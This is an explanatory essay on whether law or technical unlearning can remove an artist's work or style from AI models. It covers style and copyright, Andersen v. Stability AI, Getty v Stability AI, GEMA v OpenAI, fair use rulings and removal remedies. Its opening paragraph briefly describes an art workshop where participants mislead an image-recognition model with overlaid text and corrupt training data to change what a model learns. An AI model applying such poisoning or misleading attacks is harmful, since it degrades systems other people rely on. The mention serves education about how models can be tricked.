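Simon Weckert's *Machine Unlearning for Artists* (2026) is a workshop on how AI systems work and how to trick them. Participants can run the LAION aesthetics predictor on their own images, mislead an image-recognition model by placing text on a picture, and train a small model to tell cats from dogs. In one exercise, they corrupt training data to change what a model learns. This is closer to Nightshade than to unlearning, because it doesn't remove a work from a model.

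In *Unlearning Language*, an installation and performance by Lauren Lee McCarthy and Kyle McDonald, software prompts participants to find ways of using language that algorithms can't detect. The people are supposed to do the unlearning, by giving up habits of speech that make them easy for a machine to follow.

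## Can the law make a company remove an artist's work or style?

A court can order a company to pay for works it copied unlawfully and to destroy the copies. It is much less likely to order the removal of a style, because copyright doesn't cover style itself. It is still unclear whether a court would make a company change or delete a trained model. In November 2025, a London court ruled that the weights of Stable Diffusion contain no copies of its training pictures. A week later, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's language models contain copies of nine song lyrics.

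### Why copyright doesn't cover a style

Copyright protects a particular work, such as the drawing of fishing boats, but not ideas or methods, so anyone may draw harbours at dusk in fine hatching. If the first person to draw that way owned the style, the illustrator's former students would need permission to use it.

To win a copyright case in the United States, an artist has to show that someone copied the work and took enough of its protected expression to make the two works "substantially similar". In *The New Art Forgers*, Geddes (2026) traces the second requirement to the mid-nineteenth century and quotes a judgment from 1845: "A copy is one thing, an imitation or resemblance another." One common test is whether ordinary observers would overlook the differences unless they were looking for them. A generated lighthouse in the illustrator's hatching probably wouldn't infringe, since the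 illustrator never drew that lighthouse. A generated harbour might infringe if it had the same boats in the same positions under the same clouds as one of the illustrator's drawings, even if every line were new.

Style can still count toward infringement when it comes with copied details. In 1987, a federal court in New York ruled that the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the world as seen from Ninth Avenue. The poster showed the view east instead of west, but it repeated Steinberg's sketchy style, perspective, lettering and details of particular buildings.

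AI companies use the same distinction in their defence. In October 2026, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked a court to dismiss EVOX Productions' lawsuit over about 104,000 of its car photographs. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), the companies argue that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", that the training was fair use and that EVOX sued too late.

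Artists can also turn to trademark law, which can protect "trade dress", a distinctive look that buyers associate with one source. Five artists, including Greg Rutkowski, have made this claim against Midjourney. Its chief executive had posted a list of 4,700 artists and promoted it as describing styles the generator could produce. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), Judge William Orrick let the claim proceed. He wrote that the artists have no protection over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings", but that they could try to prove their case with specific combinations of recurring elements, together with Midjourney's use of their names. He also let them argue that the list and Midjourney's showcase of users' pictures would mislead people into thinking the artists endorsed the product.

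These claims come closest to what an artist who objects to imitation wants. But they depend on buyers recognising the artist's look, which is harder to show for a lesser-known illustrator than for Rutkowski. If the artists win, Midjourney might be able to comply by withdrawing the list and blocking the names, without changing the model's weights.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

If a model's weights contain a copy of a drawing, everyone who downloads the model makes another copy, and an order to destroy copies could cover the model. If the weights don't contain a copy, a company might be able to keep the model even after a court finds that the company copied the training pictures unlawfully.

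Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London, but during the trial it withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette. That left a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or otherwise dealing in an "article" that is an infringing copy. According to Mondaq, the judge accepted that an article can be intangible, such as a file of weights, but held that an infringing copy must actually be a copy.

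The judge found that the model's weights were not an infringing copy. In passages that Barry Sookman (2025) quotes, the judge described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" and wrote that the final weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". The developers had copied the pictures onto their computers to train the model, but the judge considered this irrelevant to whether the finished model was an infringing copy.

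In December 2025, the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if it doesn't contain an actual copy. The judge who gave permission said the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software in general. The appeal went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The High Court's ruling stands unless the Court of Appeal overturns it. Even a win for Getty wouldn't settle whether training a model in the UK is lawful, because Getty dropped that claim.

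### GEMA v OpenAI

In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training. ChatGPT reproduced them in response to very simple prompts, such as a request for the refrain of a named song. The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were so long and complex, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

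The court relied on research showing that a model can memorise training data in its weights and that people can retrieve it. It held that this memorisation counted as a copy under EU law, and that GEMA didn't have to identify which data inside the model represented each song. RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* quotes the court's ruling that both memorising the lyrics and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers infringed copyright. EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that this exception clearly didn't apply.

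The court issued an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left the amount of damages to be decided later, according to TechnoLlama. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending there.

The European Union's highest court may settle part of the dispute first. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges expected a Hungarian case, C-250/25, to clarify what counts as a reproduction. In that case, a publisher is suing Google over news articles that its chatbot reproduced. An adviser to the court, whose opinion isn't binding, has since suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

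### How far the two rulings conflict

The Munich court considered whether a model infringed copyright in nine works that it reproduced on request. The London judge had to decide whether a model becomes an infringing copy because its developers exposed it to copies during training. These are different questions, and a judge could consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second.

But the London judge also said more broadly that the weights had never stored an infringing copy, which is hard to reconcile with the near-copies of training images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion. A system that can reproduce a picture from its caption must hold most of the information needed to do so, even if the weights contain no image files. The Munich court's approach, which depends on whether people can extract the work, fits these cases better.

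The Munich reasoning also leaves most artists with little to claim. If the model memorised the fishing boat drawing from hundreds of reposts, the illustrator could argue in Munich that the weights contain it. The other 299 drawings probably wouldn't qualify, because the model cannot reproduce them. The reasoning also doesn't make the illustrator's style a copy.

The wording of the prompt also affects how strong the evidence is. Asking "What is the refrain of" a song provides almost none of the lyrics, so the words must come from the model. A long description of the boats, masts and clouds provides much of the picture, so a matching image would be weaker evidence that the model had stored the drawing.

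### Where the artists' own case stands

*Andersen v. Stability AI*, filed in California in January 2023, is the lawsuit closest to the illustrator's situation. Eight artists, including Rutkowski, are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, a company that helped develop Stable Diffusion. They want to represent a class that they believe has millions of members.

The artists claim that the companies infringed their copyrights by training on their works, and that Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing copy. In his 2024 order, Orrick said the second claim depends on whether the model in some way contains the works. He allowed that claim to proceed even though the model would hold the works only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations", but the artists still have to prove it.

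The artists' evidence includes a remark by Stability AI's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. The file is far too small to hold copies of all the images, so the remark can't be literally true. But the model does reproduce some of them, which Stability AI calls a glitch and the artists attribute to its design.

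The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported that Orrick had moved the summary judgment hearing from November 2026 to February 2027. Summary judgment lets a judge decide issues without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. In September 2026, Orrick granted the artists' request for another delay. The hearing, which will also cover whether the artists can represent a class, is now on September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The trial was due to start in April 2027 but will presumably now come after the hearing.

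The *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), which both sides filed in January, gives some reasons for the delays. The artists had trouble finding a machine-learning expert willing to testify. Stability AI had given them about 100 terabytes of training data, in more than 260,000 stored objects, with no index. The artists wanted documents showing which files belonged to which models. Stability AI replied that it had provided the data as it normally keeps them, and disputed that the artists' existing requests covered such documents. After a removal order, an artist would need the same records to check which models had used a drawing.

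The artists ask for damages, legal fees and the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of all copies that the companies made or used unlawfully. They also ask the court to decide whether to forbid the conduct in future. They don't ask for unlearning in the statement.

### When is training itself unlawful?

A court can order a remedy only if it finds that the company did something unlawful. In the United States, AI companies mainly rely on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Contreras (2026) summarises two rulings from 2025 that took different views of training:

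- **Bartz v. Anthropic:** Training a language model on books was fair use, but building a general library from pirated books was not.
- **Kadrey v. Meta:** Training would usually not be fair use, but Meta won because the authors had not presented the right evidence.

On September 29, 2026, an appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training a legal research service on Westlaw material owned by Thomson Reuters (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, takes this to mean that training is not fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. That reading is probably too broad for image generators because, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was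 not a generative AI case.

The Meta ruling could help artists whose main complaint is imitation. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that a model can harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none is similar enough to infringe. The US Copyright Office made a similar argument in May 2025 and mentioned imitation of style. On this view, the illustrator could use lawful imitations as evidence that the unlicensed copying of the 300 drawings was not fair use.

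Geddes warns that this replaces substantial similarity with "substitutive similarity", so that a work could infringe because it competes with another. That would be a serious problem for people who draw harbours in ink without copying anyone's drawing. The risk is smaller if courts consider competition only when judging fair use, as Chhabria did, because fair use only comes up once the company has copied the works. Geddes worries that courts will extend the reasoning beyond fair use.

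### What could an order remove?

In July 2026, the court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the *Bartz* case, according to Mills. The agreement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded, but not to delete or retrain any model. The authors who sued were in a weak position to demand more, since the judge had ruled that the training was fair use. The settlement covered only past conduct, so it gave Anthropic no licence for future training.

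**Infringing copies.** The artists in *Andersen* rely on section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act, which lets a court order the destruction of unlawful copies. The section also covers "articles by means of which such copies may be reproduced", a phrase written with printing plates and film negatives in mind. The artists could argue that this phrase includes a model that produces near-copies, even if the judge decides that the model's weights contain no copies. But the section doesn't require a court to order destruction, and a judge might prefer a narrower remedy for a model that mostly produces lawful pictures.

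The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has required companies to delete whole models in several settlements. In 2021, it accused Everalbum, the company behind the photo app Ever, of keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

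These were privacy and consumer-protection cases, and only the FTC could bring them. They are most relevant to artists when a company breaks a promise. If a company told artists that it had removed their works but kept training on them, the FTC could make much the same argument it made against Everalbum.

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. Bogen and colleagues note that unlearning researchers often assume this right covers trained models, though this is still debated. They think that requiring a company to delete a whole model at one person's request would probably be an extreme reading of the law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators could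 order a model's deletion in some cases.

Data protection law is of limited help to artists because it protects information about people, not their works. An illustrator's name in 300 captions is personal data, but the illustrator's fine hatching is hardly that. A company might therefore satisfy an erasure request by deleting the name from the captions and training a new model on the same drawings. Prompting the new model with the name would probably no longer produce the style, but the company would still be using every drawing.

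Whether a technical method is enough depends on what the legal remedy is meant to remove. Courts have not yet tested most of the answers below.

| Remedy | Exact unlearning | Concept erasure | Other output suppression, such as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting training files, as in *Bartz* | Only if the company also deletes the files | No | No |
| Stopping infringing outputs | Only if the outputs actually stop | Yes, as long as it works | Yes, as long as it works |
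| Destroying copies in the weights | Yes, if it covers every copy of the work and the company destroys the old weights | Unclear | No |
| Deleting a model, as in the FTC settlements | Only to build a replacement, if the order allows one | No | No |
| Erasing personal data under Article 17 | Probably, if the company also deletes the data | Unclear | Probably not, if the weights count as personal data |

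Concept erasure is hard to judge under the Munich ruling. If a memorised work counts as a copy because simple prompts can reproduce it, a company could argue that an edit which defeats those prompts has removed the copy. If a more elaborate prompt still retrieves the work, the owner could reply that the copy remains. A filter is easier to judge because it leaves the underlying model unchanged.

An order also binds only the parties to the case, so it wouldn't reach the copies of Stable Diffusion that other people have downloaded.

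### Does it matter if nobody can trace a picture to one artist?

AI companies can draw a new argument from Dai and Gifford's experiments on attribution decay. Similarity alone isn't infringement, since two people can draw similar harbours independently. If a generated harbour would have looked the same without the illustrator's drawings, the company can argue that the image doesn't derive from them. Midjourney made the related argument in *Andersen* that pictures resembling the artists' works could come from training on unregistered works or could use only unprotected elements. Orrick didn't reject this argument but left it for the stage when both sides present evidence.

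The argument is weak against a claim about training. As the artists note in their complaint, a developer has to copy the pictures on LAION's list before training on them. If that copying was unlawful, it doesn't become lawful because the model later learned much the same thing from other pictures.

It is also weak when the output is a near-copy. Even if the model memorised the fishing boats only from the poster shops' reposts, the reposts show the same drawing, so the illustrator's work is still the source. The lyrics in the Munich case were too long to match by chance, so the court didn't need to trace them to particular files.

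Companies have a better case when a picture shares only a general style with an artist's work. The artist would probably lose a copyright claim anyway for lack of substantial similarity, so the experiments mostly reinforce an existing defence. They might also help with fair use, since a company could argue that no single work contributed much to what its model produces.

Artists can respond by suing as a group, because a model can depend heavily on all their works together even if it hardly depends on any one of them. But a group claim makes it harder to decide how much each artist should receive, and attribution decay could add to that difficulty. The companies in *Andersen* already argue that questions specific to each artist will outweigh the ones they share.

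### Credit instead of removal

Geddes proposes giving artists stronger rights to credit without making it easier to prove infringement. Congress could, for example, require AI companies to disclose copyrighted training data in each output's metadata (the information stored with the file). People who liked a generated picture could then find the artists behind the style, and anyone could still work in that style.

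Geddes argues that artists used to manage without such a right because their communities expected people to give credit and because few people had the skill to imitate them. Image generators have largely removed the need for that skill. In 2023, the New York artist Tomer Hanuka found 400 generated images in his style for sale under his name.

The hard part is deciding whom to credit. A list of everything in the training set would be the same for every picture and too long to read. A short list of the most influential works would depend on attribution methods that often give different results, and for many pictures no single work has much influence. Recording any artist named in the prompt would be easier, since the service already has that text. This would miss users who describe a style without naming anyone, but it would cover the most obvious imitations.

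Credit could also harm the artist if it looks like endorsement. Hanuka's problem was that his name appeared on pictures he hadn't made, so a label would have to make clear that the artist had no part in the picture. The proposal also wouldn't help an illustrator who wants the 300 drawings out of the model, because a company could give full credit and keep using the drawings.
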